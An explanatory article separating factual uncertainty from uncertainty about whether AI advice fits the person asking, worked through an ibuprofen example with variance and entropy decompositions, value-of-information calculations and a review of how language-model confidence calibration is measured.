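# Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about whether AI advice fits the user

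## True advice that does not fit the person who asked

Advice from an AI model can fail because the model is wrong about the world or because it lacks a relevant fact about the user. A chatbot can describe a drug, a tax rule or a mortgage correctly and still give bad advice to someone whose illness, country or debts never came up in the conversation. Researchers have developed many ways to measure how well a model's confidence tracks its errors about the world, but these may not detect when it is missing facts about a person. The two problems are easy to confuse because the model should be less confident in both cases.

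### A question about back pain

An adult tells an AI model that their lower back hurts and asks whether to take ibuprofen. Ibuprofen is a common non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), and its pharmacology is well understood. MedlinePlus' *Ibuprofen*, a drug guide from the US National Library of Medicine, lists backache among the ordinary uses of the nonprescription tablets. The NHS's *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)* states that most adults can take it. A model that replies "yes, one or two 200 mg tablets with food, up to three times a day" is repeating sound guidance, and its reply is good advice for most people who ask.

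There are many exceptions. The NHS warns that ibuprofen may be unsuitable for people who have a kidney, liver or heart condition, asthma or a clotting problem, who have ever had a stomach ulcer or a stroke, or who are pregnant or trying to be. The FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label*, the US regulator's text for the over-the-counter tablets, adds people aged 60 or older and people who take blood thinners, steroids or diuretics. MedlinePlus also warns about common antidepressants such as sertraline, which someone with a sore back has little reason to mention.

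Suppose the person asking about the drug has chronic kidney disease but doesn't mention it. Every sentence in the model's answer is still true, but the advice is wrong for them because the FDA tells people with kidney disease to ask a doctor before using the drug. It gives the same instruction to people taking blood thinners. In pregnancy, the stage can matter too. MedlinePlus warns against the drug from about 20 weeks, the FDA puts its strongest warning on the last three months, and the NHS advises women to avoid it throughout pregnancy unless a doctor or pharmacist tells them otherwise. These differences create some uncertainty about the facts, but resolving them would not tell a model whether the person asking is pregnant.

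Nobody knows whether microbes live in the ocean under the ice of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons, because no spacecraft has sampled that water. An honest answer has to express a lot of doubt, but the doubt is the same for everyone. A pregnant woman and a man with failing kidneys should get the same answer, and nothing the model could ask them would improve it.

### Facts, fit and chance

The doubt about Europa is *factual uncertainty*, which means not knowing whether a claim or rule about the world is true. The doubt about the sore back is mostly *applicability uncertainty*, which means not knowing whether advice suits this user because facts about the user are missing. The *user context* is the set of facts about the user that bear on the advice, such as illness, debt, dependents, country or goals.

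Much user context affects only the details of an answer. A *decision-changing fact* is an item of user context that would change which advice is right or safe. For ibuprofen, the warnings on the packet are nearly a complete list of these facts. A fact can change the advice without ruling the drug out. The FDA says "do not use" in only a few cases, such as an earlier allergic reaction to a painkiller. It tells people with kidney disease to ask a doctor first, which still changes the right advice from "take two tablets" to "ask before you take any." Decision-changing facts can also combine. Choosing Wisely Canada, a campaign against unnecessary treatment, declines to name one best painkiller for people with heart or kidney disease, because the choice "depends on your health problems" and on the other drugs a person takes.

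Results would vary even with complete knowledge of the facts and the user. Two people with the same kidneys and the same prescriptions can take the same tablets, and one gets relief while the other gets indigestion. This remaining variation is called *outcome chance*. Because of it, a single result is weak evidence of how good the advice was. Someone with kidney disease may take ibuprofen for a few days without harm, even though the advice to take it was a poor fit.

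Researchers judge a model's confidence largely by its *calibration*, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives a thousand answers with 80% confidence and 800 are right, it is calibrated at that level; if only 600 are right, it is overconfident. Researchers measure calibration over many answers, and the result depends on what they count as right. The ibuprofen answer is always right when checked against a pharmacology textbook, but the same answer, with the same confidence, is wrong for some of the people who asked when checked against their medical records, though right for most. A model's confidence could even match that proportion on average, but it would describe everyone who asks about ibuprofen, so the kidney patient could not use it to learn whether the answer is right for her.

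### How many people ask

Many people ask AI chatbots about health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, with 22% looking for information about treatments and 15% wanting help deciding whether to see a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* cites OpenAI's count of more than 300 million people a week asking ChatGPT health questions, up from 230 million in January. EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* describes a December 2025 Rock Health survey in which 55% of those who use chatbots for health had used them to check prescription drugs and side effects.

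Health is only one of the areas in which people ask AI for advice. In Marketplace's *What are people using AI chatbots for?* (2025), the Harvard economist David Deming, who co-wrote OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, said the biggest use was "practical guidance", a category that covers personally tailored advice and instructions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a much stricter count. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and classed roughly 6% of those as requests for personal guidance. Of these requests, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

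That 6% is probably a low estimate of how often fit matters, because it includes only conversations in which people ask what "they specifically should do". It would include "Should I take ibuprofen?" but not "Is ibuprofen good for back pain?" The same person may ask either question before taking the drug, and their kidney health matters in both cases.

### What reaches the model

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns patterns from a vast body of text and writes each reply based on the text it has been given. At the start of a conversation, that may be only a dozen-word question about a sore back. Later replies can also draw on the earlier messages. A pharmacist would notice a customer's grey hair or late pregnancy without asking, but the model gets that information only if someone writes it down or shares an image.

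Many chatbots now draw on stored information about the user. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can use past chats, saved memories, standing instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. In 2026, OpenAI also began letting US users link their medical records (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*). So ChatGPT may already have the kidney diagnosis when the user asks about back pain. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which describes its 2026 memory system, includes an example of how much this can change an answer. A user asks what to buy for automatic flash in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts are compatible, but with memory it recommends a particular trigger for the user's camera housing and flash.

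Stored memory has gaps, however. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT does not retain every detail and does not search the user's history for every response. Memories also become outdated. In OpenAI's example, a model suggests takeaway food in Singapore to a user who has already flown home to California. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, by the company's own scores, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%. These gains are large, but many misses remain. Better recall also cannot supply facts the user has not shared. If a user's stored history does not mention pregnancy, she may not be pregnant, or she may have found out too recently to have mentioned it.

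A model also can't count on users to supply the missing facts. Among the chatbot health users in the Pew survey, 29% would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too comfortable or not at all. Others would gladly share a fact if they knew it mattered. A survey by the charity Kidney Care UK found that around three quarters of people with chronic kidney disease had not known, before their diagnosis, that long-term or high-dose use of NSAIDs could harm kidney function. This figure doesn't measure how many would fail to mention their kidney disease now, but it suggests that the connection is far from obvious to the people it concerns. The charity also reports that 11% found out they had the disease from an entry in the NHS app, so they could not have disclosed it before then.

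### "Who are you?", "What do you mean?" and "What do you want?"

An *underspecified question* leaves out information needed to determine the right answer. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on how language models should handle uncertainty, separates doubt about which task the user has in mind from doubt that comes from missing input. Its example of missing input is a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. For advice, it helps to classify these doubts slightly differently, by what the model would have to ask.

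"Who are you?" covers missing facts about the person and their situation. The ibuprofen question is clear, for example, but leaves out the user's kidney problems, pregnancy or prescription. The situation can also include other people. In NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough*, researchers who study advice for victims of stalking and domestic violence point out that a technically valid security step may be wrong when an abuser controls the phone, because the change could expose the victim's plans or provoke retaliation. They think an AI system should check whether a statement is true "here, for this user" as well as whether it is true at all.

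Asking "What do you mean?" addresses unclear wording. For example, someone who asks about "ibuprofen" for their back may mean the gel rather than the tablets, and the NHS considers the gel less likely to cause side effects. This is not applicability uncertainty, because the doubt is about the message and the same person could resolve it with a clearer sentence. If two people mean exactly the same thing by the same words but could still need different answers, what is missing is information about the user. The Harry Potter question could be either kind, because the user may mean "in my country" without saying which country that is, or may not have made clear whether they mean the premiere or the general release.

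Asking "What do you want?" can reveal values the user has not stated. Two adults may be in equally good health with equally sore backs, but one has to get through a shift tonight and the other would rather put up with pain than take tablets. Goals are part of user context, so not knowing them counts as applicability uncertainty. This uncertainty is harder to resolve than a missing diagnosis, which a medical record can supply, because nobody can look up what a person wants, and sometimes the person has not decided. Goals matter much less than safety warnings in advice about ibuprofen, but they may be the main consideration in advice about whether to take a new job.

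### Checking a source, or asking the user

A model can respond to factual uncertainty by searching for a better source, comparing the sources it has, or reporting that the question is open, which is all anyone can do for Europa. More evidence of this kind does little for the person with the sore back. The full FDA label would not show whether the person asking is a kidney patient, though it would show what is worth asking about. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that larger training sets cannot remove this sort of uncertainty either, since it arises at the moment of use, from what the user leaves out.

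Information from the user reduces applicability uncertainty. The model can ask whether the user has kidney disease, is pregnant or takes a blood thinner. Or it can answer at once and add a *stated condition*, a sentence specifying who the advice does or doesn't apply to, such as "not if you take blood thinners". The user can then check whether the advice fits without disclosing anything, which is an advantage for the quarter of health users who would rather not share such information.

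Asking a question and stating a condition can both go wrong. Kirchhof and colleagues describe how a model can ask so many questions that the user loses interest, give a vague or very long answer to cover every possibility, or fill in missing facts with its own assumptions and answer as if they were true. The plain "yes, one or two tablets" is an example of the last. Reading out every warning on the label would make the answer too long, so a model has to choose the few facts most likely to change the decision. Neither a question nor a condition helps a user who does not know the answer, such as someone with undiagnosed kidney disease.

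A *generic disclaimer* such as "consult a professional" is weaker than either, because it mentions no fact about the user. The healthy reader and the kidney patient see the same sentence, and neither can tell whether it is meant for them. Some users also cannot follow it. Anthropic found that people told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

A model that confuses the two kinds of uncertainty and treats the ibuprofen question as a factual one will gather more sources and become more confident in a rule that was never in doubt, but its advice will be just as likely to be wrong for the kidney patient. Users have a similar problem with a single figure such as "70% sure", because they can't tell from it whether to look for a better source or mention a prescription.

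## How total uncertainty divides into facts, person and chance

A single figure such as "70% sure" combines several doubts that probability theory can separate. Let X be the prompt, which is all the text the model has received. Let C be the user context missing from the prompt, such as a kidney diagnosis, and let K be the facts about the world that the model lacks, such as whether two drugs interact. Let Y be 1 if the advice suits the user and 0 if it does not.

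How much chance affects Y depends on how Y is scored. If a doctor with the full medical record judged the advice before anyone took a tablet, chance would hardly matter. The calculations below score Y by how things turn out for the user, so outcome chance can affect it.

### Splitting off the person

From the prompt alone, a model can at best estimate p, the share of people sending this prompt whom the advice suits. The variance of a yes-or-no result with that probability is p(1 − p), which is zero when the result is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at even odds. If the model also knew C, it could replace p with p(C), the rate for people like this user. The law of total variance, a standard identity, divides the variance accordingly:

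Var(Y|X) = E[Var(Y|X,C)] + Var(E[Y|X,C])

E is the average over the people who might have sent the prompt. The first term on the right is the variance that remains, on average, after the model learns who is asking. The second, the applicability uncertainty, measures how much p(C) varies from person to person. Adding the two terms proves the equation for a yes-or-no result. The first equals p − E[p(C)²] and the second equals E[p(C)²] − p², so their sum is p − p², which is p(1 − p).

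The same division works with entropy, which measures doubt in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit):

H(Y|X) = I(Y;C|X) + H(Y|X,C)

H(Y|X) is the total uncertainty about whether the advice suits the user, and H(Y|X,C) is the average uncertainty left after learning the user's context. The difference, I(Y;C|X), is the mutual information between Y and C given X. It measures how many bits of uncertainty learning the context would remove on average.

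### The ibuprofen question in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented and don't reflect how often ibuprofen harms people. Suppose 15% of the people who ask about ibuprofen for a sore back have a contraindication, a condition that makes the drug inadvisable. The advice to take it suits 10% of people with a contraindication and 95% of those without one. For a second question, perhaps about a heat wrap, the advice suits the same overall share of people, 82.25%, but nothing about a person predicts who will benefit.

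| | Ibuprofen | Heat wrap |
|---|---|---|
| Suits people without a contraindication | 95% | 82.25% |
| Suits people with a contraindication | 10% | 82.25% |
| Suits people overall | 82.25% | 82.25% |
| Total variance | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| Variance from not knowing the person | 0.092 | 0 |
| Variance left over | 0.054 | 0.146 |

The overall rate for ibuprofen is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.8225, so the total variance is 0.8225 × 0.1775, or 0.146. The variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 within the larger group and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 within the smaller one. The average of these, weighted by group size, is the 0.054 left over. The other 0.092 comes from the 85-point gap between the groups (0.85 × 0.15 × 0.85²).

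By this measure, 63% of the doubt about ibuprofen comes from not knowing the person. Measured by entropy, the missing context accounts for 53%, or 0.36 of 0.67 bits. The two measures differ because entropy gives more weight to small doubts, such as the 5% chance that someone without a contraindication does badly anyway. Missing context makes up more than half of the doubt under both measures, but a percentage like this means little unless the report also names the measure.

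### Splitting the rest into facts and chance

Applying the law of total variance again, this time among people with the same context, divides what is left over:

Var(Y|X) = Var(E[Y|X,C]) + E[Var(E[Y|X,C,K] | X,C)] + E[Var(Y|X,C,K)]

The three terms on the right are the contributions of the person, the facts and chance. The rules on ibuprofen are well established, so the facts term is close to zero in that example. The 0.054 is therefore mostly chance in the outcome, plus any uncertainty about the person that remains after a yes-or-no question about contraindications.

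For the heat wrap, the whole 0.146 could be chance or factual uncertainty. If it is chance, about 82 of every 100 people who follow the advice do well. If it reflects doubt about a general rule that is either true for everyone or false for everyone, all 100 do well or none do. In that case, checking the 82% would require testing many separate rules, each held with the same confidence, rather than following up the users of one piece of advice.

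The division between facts and person can also depend on which the model learns first. In another invented case, 20% of askers take a certain herbal supplement, and there is a 50% chance that the supplement reacts badly with ibuprofen. The advice fails only if the user takes the supplement and the reaction is real. It therefore suits the user with probability 0.9, and the total variance is 0.09, none of which comes from chance in the outcome.

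Suppose the model is first told whether the user takes the supplement. Its probability moves to 50% if they do and 100% if they don't, which accounts for 0.04 of the variance and leaves 0.05 for whether the reaction is real. Suppose instead it is first told whether the reaction is real. Its probability then moves to 80% if it is and 100% if it isn't, which accounts for 0.01 of the variance and leaves 0.08 for the person. The facts therefore account for more of the variance than the person in the first order, but less in the second.

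This happens because the two interact. Of the 0.09, 0.04 comes from the person alone, 0.01 from the fact alone, and 0.04 from the two together, because supplement use matters only if the reaction is real, and the reaction matters only to people who take the supplement. The shared part is counted under whichever is learned second. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an extreme example with coin flips, which can be adapted to advice. Suppose people with one gene variant need a high dose and people with the other need a low dose, but nobody knows which variant needs which dose, and the model has no information on the user's variant. Learning either fact alone leaves each dose with a 50% chance of being right, while learning both determines the correct dose, so the entire reduction in uncertainty is attributed to the fact learned second.

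One remedy is the Shapley allocation from game theory, which averages over the orders and would give 0.06 to the person and 0.03 to the fact. In a two-input model in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018), neither input explains anything alone, and the method splits their joint effect equally. But *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) describes how, when inputs are correlated, the method also assigns a share to an input that merely predicts another one. A user's age could receive a share that is due to their kidneys. For advice, it is simpler to choose an order and state it. One can account for the facts first by asking how likely the advice is to fit, given that the rule behind it is true. The choice of order hardly matters for ordinary ibuprofen questions, since little about the drug is in doubt.

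### Right on average and wrong for each group

A model that gives "82%" as its answer to both questions is calibrated on both, up to rounding, because about 82% of the people who receive the figure do well. For the heat wrap, 82% is also the right figure for each person. For ibuprofen, it is 72 points too high for people with a contraindication and 13 points too low for everyone else, and these errors cancel in the average. The overestimate is more harmful because it could persuade a kidney patient to take the tablets, while the underestimate makes healthy people slightly too cautious.

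The *grouping loss* is the part of a forecast's error that comes from giving the same score to cases with different true probabilities. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a classifier that assigns a 60% cancer risk to a group of patients, 60% of whom have cancer. It is perfectly calibrated for that group, yet everyone in one part of the group could have cancer, and only 20% of the rest. Under squared error, the grouping loss is a variance. A forecaster who tells everyone 82.25% about ibuprofen has an average squared error of 0.146, and one who says 95% or 10%, depending on the person's contraindications, has an error of 0.054. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the difference of 0.092 is the variance from not knowing the person.

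Language models show this kind of cancellation in practice. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested twelve models on four benchmarks and looked for types of question on which a model was consistently overconfident or underconfident. Some models were biased in the same direction almost everywhere, but many combinations of model and benchmark had both kinds of error, which partly cancelled in the overall score.

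But their method compares different inputs, and the kidney patient and the healthy user may type the same words. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also define the true probability in terms of the input. If the ibuprofen forecasts were scored on the prompts alone, they would have no grouping loss, and the 0.092 would count as part of what they call the irreducible loss.

*Multicalibration* is a stricter standard that requires a forecast to be calibrated within each of a chosen set of groups, even when the groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of grouping prompts by topic, so that the scores for medical questions have to be right on average. Grouping by topic would not help here, because both users are asking the same medical question. An evaluator with the users' medical records could define kidney patients as a group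 and discover the failure. A model that sees only the prompt could not fix it by replacing 82% with another single number, because the right figure is 95% for one group and 10% for the other. But it could give both figures, "95% if none of these conditions applies to you, 10% if one does", and be right for both groups without knowing who was asking.

### What a question is worth

The variance measures the model's uncertainty about the user, but not whether reducing it is worth the user's time. Decision theorists measure that by the value of information, which is how much the information would improve the best decision, on average. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and apply it to language models choosing between asking the user and acting. The model calculates the expected benefit of its best action now. It then calculates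 the expected benefit of its best action after each answer the user might give, averages those figures by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the first figure. If the result exceeds the burden of answering, the model asks the user.

Suppose advice that suits the user scores +1, advice that doesn't scores −5, and giving no advice scores 0. Without asking, recommending ibuprofen has an expected score of 0.8225 − 5 × 0.1775 = −0.065, so the model should give no advice. If it asks about contraindications and the user has none, recommending the drug has an expected score of 0.95 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.70. If the user has one, the expected score is 0.10 − 5 × 0.90 = −4.4, so the model should give no advice and score 0. Since 85% of users have no contraindication, asking raises the average score from 0 to 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.595, which is the value of the question. For the heat wrap, the question has no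 value, because the user's answer changes neither the 82.25% probability that the wrap suits them nor the best choice.

A rule based on confidence alone can't tell these cases apart. A model told to ask whenever it is less than 90% sure would ask both users a question, and with a threshold of 80%, it would ask neither. Dong and colleagues compared value of information with such thresholds in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, without any tuning. But the researchers set the payoffs and the penalty for asking a question themselves, and a chatbot would have to guess both.

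The value of the question depends heavily on the payoffs. If bad advice loses 1 point instead of 5, recommending ibuprofen to everyone is already worth 0.645, and the question adds 0.12. If bad advice loses a tenth of a point, recommending the drug has a slightly positive expected payoff even for people with a contraindication, so the question is worthless because the answer wouldn't change the recommendation. At a penalty of 20, the question is again worthless because the model should stay silent even with healthy users. The variance from not knowing the person is 0.092 in all these cases. Knowing whether the user has a contraindication changes the decision only between the two extremes, and the question is worth most when the penalty is about 4.6, where recommending and staying silent are equally good without the answer.

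The value of 0.595 also assumes that users answer correctly. If half of those with a contraindication don't know they have it and say no, the model recommends the drug to them too, and the value falls to 0.265. If users apply a stated condition, such as "not if you have kidney disease", to themselves as accurately as they would answer the question, the condition has the same value and the same weakness. Users then read an extra sentence instead of having to reply.

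The idea of weighing whether a question is worth asking is much older than chatbots. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites design principles by Eric Horvitz, who urged designers of interactive systems to account for "uncertainty about a user's goals" and to use dialogue to resolve it when the benefit justified the interruption.

### Why "aleatoric" and "epistemic" do not fit

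Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, comes from randomness or noise in the data, and they call it irreducible. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and they call it reducible. As the literature uses these terms, the split between them is not the same as the split between outcome chance and the other two kinds of uncertainty, about the facts and about the person.

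Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, use the entropy formula given earlier, with possible clarifications of the question as C. They call I(Y;C|X) aleatoric because no amount of learning would let a model answer "Who is the president of this country?" without knowing the country. Yet they also advise users to make such a question more concrete, which removes the uncertainty they describe as irreducible. Similarly, the kidney patient could remove the uncertainty caused by her missing diagnosis by supplying it in a few words.

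Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" lose their meaning in conversation. Uncertainty about the missing diagnosis is aleatoric if the model has only the text received so far, because nothing in that text can resolve it, but epistemic if the model can find out more by asking. They draw on an older engineering argument that such uncertainty is epistemic until the agent stops asking questions, then becomes aleatoric, and changes back if the agent thinks of another question. The label would then change with the model's plans, even while the patient's kidneys and what the model knows about them stay the same.

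They also show that the definitions conflict in much simpler settings. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two, that an event is certain to happen or that it is certain not to. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the remaining possibilities would call it maximal here, while those who define it by how many possibilities remain would call it close to zero. Kirchhof and colleagues list seven such schools of thought.

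Young proves that the field's standard formula for epistemic uncertainty conflicts with its standard definition, "reducible with more training data". In his construction, all the training data are coin flips that carry no information about the quantity of interest, so a million more would not help a model, but a single observation from elsewhere reveals the answer exactly. The formula counts this uncertainty as entirely epistemic, but under the definition it isn't. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on how the data are obtained, and he distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data can remove from uncertainty that only a different source can remove. This still does not separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about whether advice fits the user, since learning of a user's unmentioned pregnancy and learning whether there is life on Europa both require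 a new source.

Other researchers want to replace the labels altogether. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, call the two-way split "too crude" for language models and sort uncertainty by where it enters the process: the input, the model's parameters, the probabilities of the next word, or the procedure for choosing that word. This helps engineers locate a problem, but the input category includes awkward phrasing as well as missing information, so a typo and an unmentioned pregnancy would be classed together. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes deriving the measure of uncertainty from a decision and the losses attached to it. This is closer to what advice needs, because the value of asking about contraindications depends on those losses.

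Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the old terms, "reducible" and "irreducible", remain useful during training, when engineers have to decide which new data to collect. A model giving advice has to choose between consulting a source, asking the user and stating the odds. The categories of facts, person and chance correspond to those choices, unlike the old terms.

### Older versions of the problem

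Philosophers of probability call this the *reference class problem*. Every person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the rates alone don't determine which one to use. Suppose ibuprofen suits 70% of people over 60 and 93% of regular runners, and nobody has studied runners over 60. The probability for a 63-year-old runner could be 70%, 93% or some other figure. A narrower group resembles him more but contains fewer people to count, and the narrowest group contains only him.

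Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief rather than a frequency. On this view, "the probability that the advice suits him" is incomplete without what it is conditional on. For ibuprofen, 82% is correct given the prompt alone, and 10% is correct given the prompt and a contraindication. The mistake is to read the 82% as if it already took the contraindication into account.

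Medicine handles a closely related problem with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating how certain medical evidence is. One reason to lower a rating is *indirectness*, which *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines as a mismatch between the question a guideline panel wants to answer and the best evidence it has. The panel specifies the patients, treatment, alternative and outcome it cares about. It then compares them with those in the studies and judges how likely any difference is to change the size of the effect.

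Their clearest example is antibody treatments for covid-19. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that the antibodies reduced deaths. When the omicron variants took over, laboratory tests found that the antibodies neutralised them much less well. The results still held for the patients in the trials, but new patients were infected with different variants, and the panel strongly recommended against the drugs.

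Guyatt and colleagues also advise against lowering the rating for most differences in age, ethnicity or other illnesses, because treatments seldom have different *relative* effects in different groups. If that holds for chatbots too, general advice should fit most people. But the same relative effect can produce very different amounts of harm. If a drug raises the risk of a serious bleed by half, a person whose risk was 0.2% gains a tenth of a percentage point, while someone whose risk was 10% gains five points, so the right advice may differ between them.

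A guideline panel knows which patients it is writing for and asks whether the evidence applies to them. A chatbot may have excellent evidence about both kidney patients and healthy adults but not know which group the user belongs to. GRADE therefore offers a way to judge whether a difference between people matters, but it has no step for finding out who is asking.

### The objection that the list never ends

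All of these calculations assume that C can be written down. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that a form has a fixed number of boxes that might be empty, while an "infinite number" of facts could be missing from a conversation. The objection is that without a final list of relevant facts about the user, neither the variance from not knowing the person nor the remaining variance from chance has a definite value.

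The objection is right about the boundary between person and chance. In the ibuprofen example, 5% of users without a listed contraindication still did badly. This may have been bad luck, in which case no question would have helped. They may instead all have been taking another drug that the question didn't cover. In that case, asking about the other drug would reduce the remaining variance from 0.054 to 0.0135 and, at the earlier payoffs, add 0.21 to the value of asking. The overall figures are the same in both cases, so only data on the other drug could distinguish them. If each person were described in enough detail, including their genes and what they ate the night before, the chance term might shrink almost to nothing.

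A short list of facts is still informative, because adding a fact can only raise the person's share of the variance or leave it unchanged. The 0.092 is therefore a minimum. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove the equivalent result for grouping loss. They show that any way of dividing cases into groups gives a lower limit on the true loss, and that dividing the groups further can only bring the limit closer. If a researcher fixes a list of ten facts and finds a large share, the advice depends heavily on the person. A small share is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the list may have left out a fact that matters.

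A model doesn't need the whole list to give good advice, either. Most facts about a person have no effect on whether they should take ibuprofen, so asking about them has no value. The packet lists most of the facts that matter for ibuprofen, but nobody has printed such a list for changing careers or leaving a partner, where the facts that would change the decision may be peculiar to one user. The model also needs to know how common each fact is among the people who ask, which is the 15% in the example. That number is a fact about the world, and drug labels don't include it.

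## What a model's stated confidence measures

A model's *stated confidence*, which researchers call verbalised confidence, is the probability or verbal degree of certainty it gives when asked how sure it is of an answer. Several studies measured it in 2026, and in one of them the best models did about as well as a human tester. But most of the test questions have one right answer for everybody, so a good result is evidence about factual uncertainty and only weak evidence about whether advice suits the person who asked.

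### How a calibration test runs

ConfidenceBench, described in *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is a typical test of a model's stated confidence. In one question, someone puts a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table, and the model has to work out where the marble is. The model receives the question, four options, and an instruction to return a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 means certain and 25 means a random guess. If it returns "B" and 75, a program compares the letter with an answer key the researchers prepared in advance and records 1 for a match or 0 for a miss. After 200 questions the researchers have 200 pairs of confidence and correctness, and they calculate every score from those pairs.

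Some replies don't fit the format. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treated a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would have favored models that refuse hard questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had not planned a way to score them. In an ordinary conversation, such a hedge may be the only sign of doubt the user sees.

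### Three scores from five answers

Suppose a model answers five questions. It states 90% confidence in three answers and gets two of them right. It states 60% confidence in the other two and gets one right.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers into bins with similar confidence. It then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

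ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. The gap is 0.233 in the 90% bin (0.90 minus 0.667) and 0.10 in the 60% bin, so the ECE is 3/5 × 0.233 + 2/5 × 0.10 = 0.18. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

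Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

The five answers contribute 0.01, 0.01, 0.81, 0.16 and 0.36, which average to a Brier score of 0.27. Lower is better, and the wrong answer given with 90% confidence accounts for more than half of the total. A model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns, so exaggerating its confidence makes its expected score worse.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

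AUROC = P(a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one) + ½ P(they tie)

Pairing each of the three right answers with each of the two wrong ones gives six pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in two pairs and ties in three, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (2 + 1.5)/6 = 0.58. Chance would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

The three scores can disagree. If the model had stated 60% for every answer, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score 0.24, both better than before. But its AUROC would fall to 0.5, because the confidence would no longer help pick out the wrong answers. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found a milder version of this in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. On 842 questions, recalibrated stated confidence had a better ECE (0.037) than agreement among repeated answers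 to the same question (0.070). Yet agreement was about twice as good at ranking questions by how likely the model was to be right. Stated confidence did well on ECE because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy.

### Token probabilities and behaviour

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes stated confidence from two other signals: token probabilities and behaviour such as hedging, refusing or expressing doubt. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording.

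A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities measure different things. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out that token probabilities describe the wording of an answer rather than the claim it makes. A model may be certain that ibuprofen can relieve back pain but give a low probability to each of twenty ways of saying so. So they trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems, using its past accuracy on each type of problem as the target. On unfamiliar problems with several right answers, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22, against 0.37 for token probabilities (lower is better). Token probabilities did better on multiplication and division.

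In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model propose an answer, then used token probabilities to measure how likely the model thought that answer was to be true. Their largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration worse. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) studied chatbots further trained on human ratings. On three quiz datasets, the chatbots' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with half the expected calibration error (ECE).

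Since then, stated confidence has become the most practical signal to test, partly because many companies no longer give outsiders full access to token probabilities. Commercial models can now state a number when prompted, without the special training GPT-3 needed. The companies publish little about stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although OpenAI had included some in its GPT-4 report.

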